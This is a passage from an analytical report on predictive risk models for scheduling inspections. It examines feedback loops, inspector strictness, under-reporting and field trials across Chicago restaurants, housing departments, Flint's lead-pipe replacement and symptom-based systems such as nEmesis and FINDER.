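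Differences between inspectors also affect results outside Chicago. The legal scholar Daniel Ho argues that restaurant letter grades can differ dramatically between areas solely because different inspectors work there. *Restaurant Inspections*, an analysis of models from three cities, found that in its Raleigh data the average score of nearby restaurants was an important predictor until the analysts accounted for who the inspector was.

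### From a strict inspector to an early visit

Suppose two identical kitchens each have a refrigerator that runs slightly warm. A Purple inspector cites the first, while a Brown inspector tells the owner of the second to turn down the thermostat and records nothing. If both kitchens started at 14%, the first now scores a little over 50%, because the model counts both the Purple visit and the citation, while the second scores 4%. In the next cycle, the first kitchen goes near the top of the list and the second near the bottom. If Purple and Brown inspectors return to the same kitchens, the first is again much more likely to be cited, which again appears to confirm its score.

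If analysts then retrained the model on these records, they would find that Purple visits still produced citations about 40% of the time and Brown visits about 2%, so the weights would stay roughly the same. The model would be performatively stable and forecast citations accurately, but its forecasts would still not identify the more dangerous kitchen.

Because the model estimates a rate rather than a count, this loop preserves the original error more than it enlarges it. The error could grow if inspectors became stricter at restaurants near the top of the list or stopped visiting those near the bottom.

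Repairs also make the ranking worse. A Purple citation forces the owner to fix the refrigerator, while the Brown inspector's advice may not have worked. The earliest visits could therefore go to kitchens that strict inspectors have already made safer.

The model's design permits this loop, but neither audit observed it. Neither mentions the city retraining the model. Without retraining, the weights stay fixed, and a strict visit can affect later scores only through the inputs.

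Inspector strictness probably also accounts for much of the simulated seven-day gain. In the test, the model placed all 99 restaurants linked to Purple inspectors among the first 234 visits, and 43 of them had critical violations. If the ordinary schedule had spread those 43 evenly over the two months, the model moved about 21 of them from the second half to the first, compared with a total net improvement of 37. Singh and colleagues also doubt that the department could carry out such a schedule, because Purple inspectors would be busy at the start while the others waited, then idle later. If other inspectors took over some of the Purple visits, they would probably cite fewer violations.

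### Delays by region

Inspectors tend to work in particular parts of the city, so a ranking by inspector is partly a ranking by neighbourhood. Purple inspectors made 98% of their visits in the centre, the North Side and the Far North Side. Brown inspectors made 80% of theirs in the Northwest, West, Southwest and Far Southwest, where Purple inspectors made eight visits in four years.

Singh and colleagues repeated the city's simulation over sixteen periods of 60 days and calculated how long it took to find critical violations in each of nine regions. Under the ordinary schedule, the detection time in every region was close to the citywide average. Under the model's schedule, detection was faster than average in four regions and slower in five, including two where it was at least ten days slower. The slower regions included the four where inspectors in the Brown group did most of their work.

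If the model's average gain was again about seven days, a ten-day delay would mean that restaurants with violations in the two slowest regions waited at least three days longer than they would have without the model. These delays are simulated, and the real ones depend on how closely the director followed the scores. The researchers found only small differences by race and income, but they had to assume that a restaurant serves the people who live around it.

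Singh and colleagues also trained a version of the model without the six inspector inputs. This narrowed the gaps between groups of inspectors, but Purple visits still came first and Brown visits last, and there was no clear improvement for the regions. They think the remaining inputs are correlated with the inspectors. Since the labels still reflect each inspector's strictness, the model can learn it indirectly, for example by giving more weight to a characteristic common on the North Side. Keeping each inspector group's workload fixed and reordering inspections only within it did much better, as discussed later with the other corrections.

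### Hit rates before and after 2015

In the earlier audit, Kannan and colleagues looked for an effect in the city's real inspections. They collected records of 50,462 routine inspections and 17,088 complaint inspections from January 2010 to June 2018, and compared monthly hit rates before and after January 2015, when they say the department started using the model. They reasoned that if the model helped inspectors catch problems earlier, routine inspections should find violations at least as often as before, and inspections prompted by complaints should find them no more often, because some of the problems would already be gone.

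Hit rates rose in both routine and complaint inspections. In routine inspections, five types of critical violation, including temperature and hygiene violations, became more common, and one, cross-contamination, became less common. The model does not decide which restaurants the public complains about, so it cannot easily explain the higher hit rate in complaint inspections. Kannan and colleagues suggest that openings and closures had changed the mix of restaurants, or that better training had made inspectors stricter. Health department staff told them that the cause could be changes made to the inspection programme after feedback from the state.

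Reordering inspections is unlikely to raise the routine hit rate much. If inspectors reach the same restaurants over a full cycle, a new order changes when they find violations but has little effect on how many they find. The model could have raised the rate if the department was skipping low-scoring restaurants, but a before-and-after comparison with no control group cannot separate that effect from that of stricter inspectors.

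If inspectors became stricter at about the time the model arrived, records from before and after 2015 reflect different standards. A model retrained on the newer records would predict higher risk across the city even if the kitchens had not changed.

### The claim that inspectors reach every restaurant

Kannan and colleagues considered the risk of a feedback loop to be fairly low, because the model only sets the order of visits and the department inspects every establishment. But the department was not keeping up with its inspections. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Chicago Department of Public Health Food Establishment Inspections* (2016) concluded that it had been out of compliance for years and could not say when, if ever, it had last met the legal standard. In 2015, the model's first year, the Chicago Office of Inspector General found the following:

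| City's risk category | Required routine inspections | Establishments that received them |
|---|---|---|
| High, such as restaurants | Two in 2015 | 3,566 (43.9%) |
| Medium, such as grocery stores | One in 2015 | 2,478 (80.1%) |
| Low, such as bars | One in 2014 or 2015 | 1,078 (24.8%) |

These percentages imply that about 4,600 high-risk establishments missed at least one required visit and about 3,300 low-risk ones had no routine inspection in two years. The audit called for 56 more inspectors when the city had 38, and the city thought it could hire 20, according to CBS News' *Inspector General Completes Follow Up To November Audit Of Food Inspection Program*.

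The missing visits affect the model unevenly. Most of the low-risk establishments were probably missing because of the city's older risk categories, and the model was meant to order visits among the high-risk ones. Nearly all the high-risk establishments may have received one visit in 2015, and therefore a label. But when the department can't finish its second round, the list's order helps determine which restaurants get a second visit. If the department follows the scores, restaurants with strict inspectors will tend to be inspected twice and those with lenient inspectors once. Owners who are inspected only once have one fewer inspection to prompt repairs, so a hazard can last longer.

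Even with complete coverage, inspectors could react to the schedule. Kannan and colleagues note that inspectors who see a restaurant near the start of their list may realize it has priority and judge it more strictly. Nobody has measured how often this happens in Chicago. The director's adjustments would make a restaurant's position a less reliable clue to its score.

A schedule can also influence inspectors who have no idea what it means. Ibanez and Toffel (2017), in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, studied thousands of food-safety inspections and found that:

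- inspectors cited 3.15% fewer violations with each successive visit of the day;
- they cited 5.07% fewer when a visit risked making their working day longer than usual;
- they cited 1.51% more for every violation they had found at the previous establishment they visited, which was a different business.

Ibanez and Toffel attribute the first pattern to fatigue and the third to the inspector's mood and expectations after seeing a badly run business.

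By these estimates, the fourth visit of the day yields about 9% fewer citations than the first. An inspector cites about 8% more violations after visiting a restaurant with six violations than after visiting a restaurant with one. A list sorted by risk score sends inspectors from one poor kitchen to the next, so it could increase citations at high-scoring restaurants even if their true condition stayed the same. If inspectors also visit the riskiest places first each morning, fatigue would reduce citations at the low-scoring ones. Both effects would make the model look more accurate than it is.

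These effects are small compared with the seventeenfold difference in hit rates between Brown and Purple inspectors. They would still matter if a department retrained its model every year, because they push the labels toward the existing scores. The published version of the study, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, estimates that inspectors would detect 11% more violations if the carry-over from one visit to the next doubled and the effects of the daily schedule disappeared.

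### The 2018 food code and the model's current status

On 1 July 2018 Chicago changed its food code, reorganizing the violation categories that the model used for its label and two of its inputs. The old code had divided violations into 14 critical, 15 serious and 16 minor ones. *Food Inspections*, the Chicago Department of Public Health's public dataset of inspection results, includes a note that the change affects the data.

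This is a concept shift from outside the model. It is easier to recognize than a feedback loop because the date is known and the new rules applied to every restaurant at once, regardless of its score.

Retraining on the new records alone would have been difficult. Kannan and colleagues, writing when only a year of results was available, warned that this might be too little because the department inspects some establishments only once every one or two years. They recommended matching the old violation codes to the new ones so that analysts could still use the older inspections. But matching the codes would not show whether inspectors apply the new rules as strictly as the old ones. The new code requires inspectors to mark items explicitly as in or out of compliance, which Kannan and colleagues expected to make them more consistent. If that happened and Brown inspectors began to cite more violations,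 the old weights would rank their restaurants even further below where they belonged.

The department was already using the model when the new code took effect, so it has no records under the current rules from a time when the model did not affect scheduling. To measure the model's effect on the data, analysts would have to compare newer inspections with older ones, whose labels have slightly different meanings.

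It is unclear whether Chicago still uses the model in 2026. As of August 2024, the city's code repository, *food-inspections-evaluation* (2014), had not changed since April 2019, according to an index of open-source projects. However, the department may have run a different version of the code. The Pacific Research Institute's *Freedom v. efficiency*, a think-tank article from 2025, treats the programme as current and reports that the city began adding AI to it in 2023. But it wrongly describes the 2014 simulation as a contest between two teams of inspectors, so it is weak evidence of what the department does now.

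### Restaurants that clean up before anyone visits

Newer systems try to reduce their dependence on past inspections by adding other data. Google's FINDER, which Chicago also tried, uses search and location data (covered in the section on field trials). Bhat, Zhu and Gupta (2026), in *Continuous Risk-Based Scheduling for Food Safety Inspection*, used online reviews in Santa Clara County, California. They tested two kinds of score against eight restaurants that the county had closed because of vermin.

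The first score used only the restaurant's inspection history. It started with the points lost at the last inspection and halved them about every 69 days. It flagged none of the eight before they closed. Several had received respectable marks at their last visit, and the others had not lost enough points to reach the threshold. Because of the halving, a restaurant also looks safer the longer it goes without an inspection. In Chicago's model, by contrast, each year since the last inspection raises the odds of a violation by about 10%. A department that used the Santa Clara score alone to choose 30% of its restaurants, as the researchers did in a separate simulation, would tend to leave the same places unvisited year after year.

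The second score added Google Maps and Yelp reviews. A language model picked out the reviews that described a safety hazard, and the score counted only those posted since the last inspection, because an inspector had already had a chance to check anything older. This score flagged seven of the eight restaurants, on average 117 days before they closed. Eight cases is a very small sample, and Bhat and colleagues chose some of the settings using the same eight restaurants.

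The score also flagged two of six comparison restaurants that never closed, which would usually count as false alarms. An inspector visited one of them soon after the reviews appeared, and its inspection score rose from 84 to 100. The reviews may have been wrong, or the owner may have read them and cleaned the kitchen. Either way, the label would be "not closed." Bhat and colleagues therefore describe their precision of 0.78 (seven of the nine flagged restaurants closed) as agreement with closure labels, not as proof that the flags were correct.

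This problem is similar to that of the flagged building that did not burn, but a closure label has another weakness. The county closes a restaurant only after an inspection, so a restaurant with vermin that was never inspected would also count as "not closed". A model retrained on these labels would learn that reviews mentioning cockroaches are a poor sign of danger wherever owners responded to them quickly or inspectors never came.

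Reviews also create a selection problem, because customers review some restaurants far more often than others. Ho warns that targeting inspections with big data could shift enforcement away from minority and immigrant areas and reproduce the digital divide in regulation.

Bhat and colleagues propose a way to tell whether a flagged restaurant cleaned up or the flag was a false alarm. They would send inspectors to some flagged restaurants, withhold the flags on others, and compare what the inspectors find.

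## Evidence from housing and lead inspections

Housing inspectors often visit only after a tenant complains, and then need someone to open the door, whereas a health inspector can walk into a restaurant during opening hours. Housing records therefore reflect who complains and who lets inspectors in, as well as the condition of the building.

### Complaints and access

Many American housing departments still wait for tenants to report hazards, according to *Mitigating Home Environmental Asthma Triggers in Subsidized Housing*. Some tenants may not report them because they fear their landlord will retaliate. The public health researcher Katharine Robb says the most vulnerable residents are the least likely to file complaints, in Data-Smart City Solutions' *Hiding in Plain Sight*.

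Robb worked with Chelsea, Massachusetts, a small city near Boston where almost 70% of residents rent. Tenants there rarely complained, so in 2015 the city began inspecting properties without waiting for complaints. Inspectors chose properties mainly by their exteriors, but they told Robb that violations often can't be clearly seen from outside. They found violations in about 45% of their visits. Robb's team trained a model on 1,611 of these inspections and estimated that 81% of the 600 highest-scoring properties would have a violation. Chelsea planned to test the model in the field but suspended routine inspections in March 2020, so the 81% estimate remains untested.

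Inspections on a compulsory schedule don't depend on complaints. New Jersey requires municipalities to inspect many older rental homes for lead paint hazards when the tenant changes or every three years, whichever comes first. *High‐Resolution Housing Data for Primary Prevention* uses the results of these inspections to check whether a home's age predicts what inspectors find. But the law exempts buildings of several flats that have been on the state's register for at least ten years and have no outstanding lead violations, so a hazard that nobody has recorded in such a building can stay unrecorded.

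### Estimating what tenants don't report

When nobody complains about a building, the city can't tell whether it is in good condition or its tenants aren't reporting problems. Kontokosta, Hong and Korsberg (2017), in *Equity in 311 Reporting*, tried to distinguish these cases for heat and hot water complaints to 311, New York's non-emergency number. They trained a model on violations from earlier winters and building characteristics such as age, value and ownership, then compared its predictions for the winter of 2016–17 with that winter's complaints from 139,993 buildings.

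In 19,317 buildings (13.8%), the model predicted a violation but nobody complained. In 7,498 (5.4%), someone complained although the model predicted no violation. The first group was in neighbourhoods with lower rents and incomes and more residents with limited English.

The estimated number of silent buildings is probably too high. Kontokosta and colleagues' counts imply that the model predicted violations in about 24% of buildings, whereas inspectors had cited only 5% over the three earlier winters. The researchers had dropped many buildings without violations to balance the training data, which makes violations look more common than they are. The 5% may also be too low, because inspectors can cite only the buildings they visit. Without an independent record of which apartments were cold, the true number is unknown.

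Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, found a way to estimate how quickly people report a problem without knowing the true conditions. The first report shows that the problem exists. Any further reports before the city responds show how often people report such a problem once it is there:

reporting rate = (reports after the first) ÷ (days between the first report and the city's response)

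Both quantities are totals over all problems of the same type. Suppose residents report 100 fallen branches, the city takes ten days to respond to each, and 50 more reports arrive in the meantime. That is 50 reports in 1,000 branch-days, or one per branch every 20 days. If people report independently and at a steady rate, a branch will also lie for an average of 20 days before anyone first reports it.

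Liu and colleagues applied the method to 223,416 requests about New York's street trees from 2017 to 2020. They estimated that residents took 2.2 days to report a typical hazardous tree in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For less visible problems with roots, sewers or sidewalks, they estimated 111 days in Manhattan and 221 in Queens. Areas that reported problems faster had no more reported problems per tree, and if anything slightly fewer, so the number of complaints would have been a poor guide to how readily people complain.

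The method works for problems that many strangers can see. Liu and colleagues note that it does not easily handle private problems, such as bed bugs in an apartment, because the few people who know about them are likely to talk to each other. It might work for a broken street door, but most hazards that housing inspectors look for are indoors.

Agostini, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing*, used reports from neighbouring areas to infer where floods went unreported. If every area around a district reports flooding after a storm and the district reports none, it probably flooded too. Their model gives each census tract, an area of a few thousand people, a hidden state (flooded or not) that tends to match its neighbours' states. The probability that a flooded tract reports depends on its population, income, education, race,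 age and home ownership. The model assumes that nobody reports a flood that didn't happen.

The researchers fitted the model to reports from the first hours after Hurricane Ida in 2021, when 177 of 2,221 tracts had reported flooding, and predicted which tracts would report over the following days. The AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.63 and 0.65 for two methods that ignored under-reporting. Combining data from three storms, they estimated that the reporting rate for white residents was 24% higher than for Black residents, 18% higher than for Hispanic residents and 12% higher than for Asian residents. Tracts with more renters also reported less.

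A simpler version of the model, which assumed that all flooded tracts report at the same rate, predicted the later reports just as well. But help would have gone to different places under the two versions, and non-white areas had lower priority under the simpler one. Accuracy at predicting reports could not be used to tell which version was better at finding floods. In simulations with known floods and unequal reporting, the full model's AUC for unreported floods was 0.64, while the simpler one's was 0.52, barely better than guessing.

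This method suits floods because water spreads between neighboring properties. A landlord's neglect usually affects only their own property, so the method would rate a neglected building on a well-kept street as safe if nobody had reported problems there.

### Training a model on complaints

In *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (2025), Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues measured what a model learns from complaints. They combined 9.6 million complaints to New York's 311 line with about a million inspection ratings, such as scores for street and park conditions, leaving out inspections that complaints had probably prompted. They trained one model on complaints alone and another on complaints and ratings together, then tested both on later data.

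| Trained on | Correlation with inspection ratings | Correlation with complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints only | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| Complaints and ratings | 0.53 | 0.24 |

The complaints-only model was much better at predicting complaints but almost useless for predicting conditions, so a department that tested both models on the next year's complaints would choose the wrong one.

The ratings cover streets, parks, rats, food businesses and consumer complaints, but not the insides of apartments, where under-reporting could be more or less severe. When Balachandar and colleagues removed most of the ratings for rats, a model trained on both ratings and complaints lost less accuracy than one trained on ratings alone. But a 2018 study they cite, by Casey, Wilson and Yokum, found that complaints about rodents in Washington, D.C. did not accurately predict inspection results.

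Complaints arrive whether or not an inspector visits, so a model trained on them avoids *selective labels*. It still has a feedback problem when tenants in different neighbourhoods report violations at different rates. Suppose that 15% of buildings in each of two neighbourhoods have a violation, and that tenants report 60% of the violations in the first and 20% in the second. The model scores the first neighbourhood at 9% and the second at 3%, so inspectors go to the first. If repairs there cut the violation rate to 5%, both neighbourhoods score 3%, although the second has three times the violation rate. Retraining on newer complaints can't correct this error.

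### The Washington, D.C. housing pilot

Washington's Department of Consumer and Regulatory Affairs responded to tenants' complaints and also inspected rental properties chosen at random, so it already had labels that did not depend on complaints. *Can we predict housing code violations?* describes a model that The Lab @ DC, a research team in the city government, built to improve on the random selection. The model used census data, tax records, building permits and previous violations.

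In 2018 inspectors visited 260 properties that the model rated likely to have a violation and found violations at 24% of them, compared with 50% in the department's random inspections. Chance can't explain this gap. If the true rate at the chosen properties had been 50%, inspectors would have found violations at about 130 of them, give or take 16, instead of about 62.

The Lab @ DC suggested that the inspectors might have missed most violations because they saw only the outside of each building. Going inside would have required an appointment with the landlord. If half of all rental properties have a violation, but only a third of those violations are visible from outside, random exterior inspections would find violations at about 17% of properties, and the model's 24% would be an improvement. If two-thirds were visible, random exterior inspections would find violations at about 33% of properties,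 and the model would do worse than random selection.

The other suggestion was a change in how staff entered data. If the department began recording violations differently after the model's training data ended, the model could have failed the test even if it correctly predicted what the old records would have shown. Inspectors might also have logged fewer violations under the new procedure, whatever a property's score.

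A feedback effect is possible too, although The Lab @ DC does not list it. Past violations were one of the model's inputs, and owners may have repaired their buildings after inspectors cited them. The model would then have sent inspectors back to some buildings that had already been repaired.

The pilot couldn't separate these explanations because it had no matching comparison group. The 50% came from the department's ordinary random programme, and nobody had inspected a random set of exteriors in the same months under the same data-entry rules. A random set of 260 exteriors would have had about an 80% chance of detecting an 11-percentage-point gap between the model and random selection, but could easily have missed the gaps of seven to nine points in the examples above. Full inspections of some of the 260 properties would have shown how much the exterior visits missed.

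The department stopped using the model but kept a by-product of the project that automated random selection, which an employee had previously done by hand from a spreadsheet. This was arguably the more useful result, since random inspections supply labels from the whole housing stock.

### San Jose's model and its field trial

San Jose, California, had a feedback loop in its housing inspection rules before it had a risk model. The city inspects buildings with three or more units and places each in one of three tiers. According to the City of San José's *Inspection Service Tiers*, buildings with more violations and verified complaints go into Tiers 2 and 3, where inspectors visit more often and owners pay higher fees. More visits give inspectors more chances to find violations, which can keep a building in its tier. Owners in Tier 1 can certify their own buildings each year, so city inspectors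 collect the least data on the buildings with the best records.

The fees work in the opposite direction, because an owner can save money by making repairs and moving to a better tier. After the city introduced tiers in 2015, the share of inspected properties with serious violations rose from 46% to 59%, according to Data Science for Social Good's *Data-Driven Inspections for Safer Housing in San Jose, California*. The comparison has no control group, so the rise could be due to better targeting or stricter inspectors.

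Data Science for Social Good, a programme that builds statistical tools for public agencies, compared more than 100,000 models for choosing the city's next 300 inspections. The most useful inputs included past violations, which raise a building's score after a visit, and the time since the last inspection, which resets after a visit and lowers the score. Violations at nearby properties also raised the score, so one strict inspection could raise scores along a whole street. A lack of recent building permits raised it too, and owners can change that by applying for a permit.

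The team then designed a field trial to run until December 2017, listing the 400 properties with the highest scores and the 400 that the city would have inspected next under its usual rules. About half the properties on each list were also on the other, which left only about 200 on each for comparing the two methods. The trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 14 percentage points in the hit rate, but would have missed most smaller gains. It also included no randomly chosen properties, so it could not have measured how many violations both methods overlooked.

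San Jose and its partners do not appear to have published the outcome. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani went back to the city's historical data in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2020) and found that the model's hit rate was roughly double that of random selection. Early versions of the model found a larger share of the serious violations in higher-income areas than in lower-income ones. Rodolfa and colleagues set separate score cut-offs for the two kinds of area to equalize those shares, and the hit rate changed by less than one percentage point. But the historical labels come from inspected buildings, so the adjustment can't account for violations in buildings that inspectors never reached.

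### Digging for lead in Flint

Flint, Michigan, offers a much cleaner test of what happens when a model's predictions determine which data it receives. In April 2014 the city began taking water from the Flint River without treating it to prevent corrosion, and lead leached from old pipes into the drinking water. The city had to replace the hazardous service lines, the pipes that connect homes to the water main, but its records did not reliably show which homes had them.

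A dig settles that question, which a housing inspection rarely does. The pipe is copper, lead or galvanized steel, regardless of how strict the crew is or how high the risk score is. The owner can't repair it before the crew arrives, and once a crew has replaced a hazardous pipe, nobody needs to predict its material again. Of the five ways using a model can distort later data, the main one left in Flint is the lack of labels from places nobody visits.

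That problem appeared immediately. Officials first chose homes that had high lead levels in their water or housed young children, pregnant women or elderly people. *ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018), by university researchers who were helping the city, reports that 165 of the first 171 digs of the main programme (96%) found lead, although city records had suggested 40%. By late 2016 the researchers estimated that the city needed 20,600 to 37,100 replacements. The estimate proved far too high, partly because the early digs were in three neighbourhoods with a great deal of lead.

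The researchers wanted data from the rest of the city, but a full excavation cost $2,500 to $5,000. They used hydrovac trucks instead, which open a small hole with a jet of water and a vacuum hose for as little as $250. The city let them choose many of these sites. They picked some to form a representative sample and others because they were of particular interest.

Their model had two layers. The first combined many decision trees to estimate the chance that each home had a hazardous pipe, based on its age, value, location and city records. The second adjusted the estimates by voting precinct. Where a precinct had few digs, it pulled the estimates towards the citywide pattern, so that two or three unlucky digs could not skew them too much. In a test on homes held back from training, the AUC was about 0.94. The test included only homes that crews had chosen to dig, so the figure is weaker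 evidence of the model's accuracy in the rest of the city.

### Choosing some digs in order to learn

Abernethy and colleagues used different rules for choosing where to replace pipes and where to inspect them. Replacement crews went to the homes with the highest estimated risk, because their job was to remove lead. For inspections, which were done by hydrovac digging, the researchers proposed a lottery that favoured homes where the model was uncertain.

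If a crew excavates a home with a safe pipe, the city wastes about $2,500. A $250 hydrovac dig avoids that waste, so it is worth doing first whenever the chance of a safe pipe is above 10%. If a home has a 99% chance of a hazardous pipe, it is better to send the replacement crew straight away. A dig is worth more when its result also improves the estimates for similar homes.

The researchers tested their rule in a simulation on about 6,500 homes whose pipes were already known to be safe or unsafe. In the simulation, 2.0% of replacement visits found a safe pipe, compared with the actual 18.8%, and each successful replacement cost 10.7% less. The cheap check alone would produce part of this saving, without any learning. The simulation also did not include crews' travel time between homes.

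The rule with the highest hit rate in the hydrovac digs did not save the most money. Always checking the riskiest homes found a hazardous pipe 91% of the time, and choosing homes at random found one 63% of the time. The proposed rule, which concentrated on homes with a risk of around 70%, saved more money than either. A department that judged its exploratory inspections by how many violations they found would have preferred to always check the riskiest homes.

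### The year without the model

By the end of 2017, crews had dug at 8,833 homes and replaced pipes at 6,228 of them, or about 70%, according to Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019). The city then hired the engineering firm AECOM, which set the model aside. By mid-December 2018, its crews had dug at 10,531 properties and found only 1,567 with pipes to replace, or 15%.

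The decision was partly political. The mayor wanted digs in every ward and at every house on a chosen block, because residents asked why the crew had done their neighbour's house and not theirs. AECOM's project manager thought people would not trust a computer model's prediction that their pipes were safe. But some of the fall would have happened anyway, because crews had already worked through many of the areas with the most lead.

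The model's predictions still worked well as a ranking. Between January and August 2018, crews found lead in 156 of 163 digs in the Fifth Ward, where the model predicted the most. They found it in 46 of 1,220 digs in the Second Ward.

The poorly targeted digs were expensive, but they also tested the model in places where it would never have sent a crew. Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz (2020), in *Getting the Lead Out*, compare its forecasts with the results in the five precincts where crews dug most:

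| Precinct | Digs in 2018 | Expected hit rate | Actual hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 417 | 14% | 0% |
| 10 | 346 | 20% | 3% |
| 48 | 318 | 35% | 35% |
| 22 | 267 | 5% | 0% |
| 9 | 217 | 23% | 5% |

Excluding precinct 48, where the forecast was right, the model predicted about 190 hazardous pipes and crews found about 20. The model was trained mostly on data from areas with a lot of lead, and it overestimated the risk elsewhere. The error inflated estimates of how much work remained, and it would have made it harder to tell residents there that their pipes were probably safe. It did not spoil the ranking, since these precincts were near the bottom either way.

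The city could have found this out far more cheaply. If 14% of the homes in precinct 8 had hazardous pipes, digs at 30 randomly chosen homes would have had only a 1% chance of finding none. Hydrovac crews failed to reach the pipe in 20% to 25% of attempts, so 30 results would have taken about 40 attempts and cost about $10,000. Excavating all 417 homes would cost about $1.25 million at $3,000 each, the price Webb and colleagues use for a dig without a replacement.

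Hydrovac digs can also miss lead. In mid-2018 workers found lead in some pipes that had seemed to be copper, because the small holes had not exposed enough of the pipe. The mayor then switched to full excavation.

### The return to the model

Webb and colleagues' cost formula gives about $22,000 per hazardous pipe replaced at a 15% hit rate and about $6,300 at 70%. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had already sued over Flint's water, went back to court over the 2018 programme, and the city agreed to use the model again. In 2019 the hit rate returned almost to its earlier level.

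The model affected only the order in which Flint checked addresses, because the city eventually checked nearly all of them. The work took years, and in March 2024 a federal court found the city in contempt for missing its deadlines, according to NRDC's *Concerned Pastors for Social Action v. Khouri*. Crews removed the last known active lead service line on July 31, 2026, the State of Michigan (2026) announced. Of about 31,930 addresses, 11,600 had their lines replaced, 18,950 had copper lines, and 1,380 had their lines cut and capped, according to Michigan Public's *End of the Line* (2026).

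These totals allow a rare check on a forecast for places that nobody had yet inspected. In late 2018 Eric Schwartz, one of the model's designers, estimated that 4,964 to 6,119 homes still had hazardous lines. Subtracting the roughly 7,800 replacements made by then leaves about 3,800 later replacements, or about 5,200 if the lines that crews disconnected are included. The higher figure is within Schwartz's range, but the lower one is well below it. Which is more accurate depends on how many of the disconnected lines were hazardous. Michigan Public counts them all as lead, but according to the City of Flint's *Flint Reaches Historic Milestone*, crews disconnected lines where owners could not be found or refused access, so some may never have been inspected.

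## Field trials that test targeted against ordinary or random inspections

Flint could check its forecasts because crews eventually reached almost every address. A department that will never reach every building needs a field trial that compares the buildings a model picks with buildings inspectors visit for other reasons.

Some trials test whether targeted inspections find more violations on the day of the visit. Others follow sites for years afterward and count injuries or fires, which shows how much inspections change the records used to train the next model.

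### Washington's fire inspectors

The Lab @ DC trained a model on past fires in Washington's commercial buildings, which include apartment buildings with more than four units, and used it to sort the buildings into eight risk tiers. Buildings in the top three tiers were far more likely to have fires than the rest. The team then ran a randomised evaluation, giving inspectors lists of buildings from the top tier, which held about 1,500. Because the trial was randomised, it had a matching comparison, which the city's housing pilot had lacked.

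Inspectors with the lists found no more fire-code violations than usual, even though the model predicted fires well. The Lab @ DC thinks this is partly because violations are common in commercial buildings, so inspectors were likely to find some wherever they went. If inspectors find a violation in 60% of buildings without a model, even a perfect list can raise that rate by only two-thirds. In Chicago's restaurants, where 14% of routine inspections led to a critical citation, a perfect list could raise the rate sevenfold.

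Inspectors also may not enter some of the spaces where fires are most likely to start, such as apartment kitchens, so they may not find more violations even when a high score is correct.

The project summary does not give the number of inspections or the hit rates, so the trial may have missed a modest gain. The team encouraged inspectors to use the lists but did not require it. If many inspectors inspected other places instead, the comparison understates what the lists could do.

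In a wider comparison, inspectors had found more violations in buildings with scores in the top half than in those in the bottom half. The scores therefore help predict violations, but not well enough to separate the top tier from the tiers just below it. This comparison is weaker evidence than the randomised one because inspectors may have visited low-scoring buildings in response to complaints, for example, which would narrow the gap.

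The city now has a dashboard that marks each building "high" or "low", depending on which half its score falls in, instead of showing the score. Half of all commercial buildings are marked "high", so inspectors still have to choose among thousands. This reduces the model's influence on the next year's data, but the records will then reflect inspectors' own habits, which analysts find harder to correct for than a score.

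### Restaurants flagged by Twitter posts

The health district for Las Vegas ran a three-month trial in early 2015 that dealt with two problems in Chicago's data, strict inspectors and inspectors who guess the score. Sadilek, Kautz and colleagues (2017), in *Deploying nEmesis*, describe the system behind it, which worked as follows:

1. It collected Twitter posts that people sent from within 50 metres of a restaurant or other food venue.
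2. It followed those people's posts for the next five days, even after they had left the city.
3. A language model scored each post for signs of food poisoning.
4. The system ranked venues by the number of customers who seemed to have fallen ill.

When the system flagged a venue, the health district sent an inspector to that venue and to a control venue of similar location, size, cuisine and permit type. The inspector did not know which was which. Because the same person judged both venues in a pair, a strict inspector raised the count at both.

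Inspectors visited 142 venues, half of which had been flagged. They gave the flagged venues an average of nine demerits and the controls six, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.019). A critical violation carries five demerits and a major one three, so the average gap was equivalent to one major violation.

The comparison of bad grades is less convincing. Eleven flagged venues and seven controls got a C or worse, which Sadilek and colleagues call a 64% improvement. Eleven is 57% more than seven, and the 64% appears to be seven divided by eleven. If the two groups had been equally risky, a gap this large would occur by chance about a third of the time. Grades are also a worse measure than demerits for studying feedback, because a repeated violation lowers the grade by one rank, so a venue's grade depends partly on what an inspector recorded last time.

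The researchers estimated that the system could prevent more than 9,000 illnesses a year in Las Vegas. They assumed that each of the four extra bad venues would otherwise have caused an average outbreak, with 17.8 people ill. Scaled up to a year, that implies about 500 outbreaks. The district had averaged 7.3 investigations of foodborne illness in the same three months of earlier years. Many outbreaks go unreported, but probably not enough to explain the gap. Investigations fell to five during the trial, but this is also weak evidence that the system prevents illness, since an average of 7.3 would produce five or fewer in about one year out of four.

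The trial is more informative about feedback than about illness. The language model learned from 8,000 posts labelled by paid online workers, and none of its training data came from inspections. Customers post about stomach aches whether or not an inspector has visited. If an inspector gets a kitchen cleaned up, fewer customers should fall ill, and the venue drops down the ranking, as it should. The posts are still a selective source. On a typical day only about 600 people posted from near a food venue, and about 12 posts strongly suggested illness. Restaurants whose customers don't use Twitter would seldom appear on the list, however dirty their kitchens.

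The system flagged a seafood business that was missing from inspection records because it had no permit. The system could find it because it took its list of venues from Google's maps instead of the permit database.

### Restaurants flagged by Google searches

Sadilek later worked on a larger system at Google called FINDER, described in *Machine-learned epidemiology* (Sadilek, Caty and colleagues, 2018). It used the search and location records of people who had agreed to share their location. For each restaurant, it calculated the share of visitors who searched for symptoms of food poisoning within three days. Each morning it sent a list of suspect restaurants to health departments in Las Vegas (May to August 2016) and Chicago (November 2016 to March 2017). The inspectors did not know whether FINDER had prompted a visit.

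| Inspections | Cities | Number | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted by FINDER | Both | 132 | 52.3% |
| Routine | Both | 9,495 | 22.7% |
| Prompted by FINDER | Chicago | 71 | 52.1% |
| Prompted by complaints | Chicago | 1,291 | 39.4% |

According to the paper's abstract, the restaurants FINDER identified were 3.1 times as likely to be unsafe as those existing methods identified. That figure is an odds ratio, but the share of unsafe restaurants was about twice as high among those FINDER identified.

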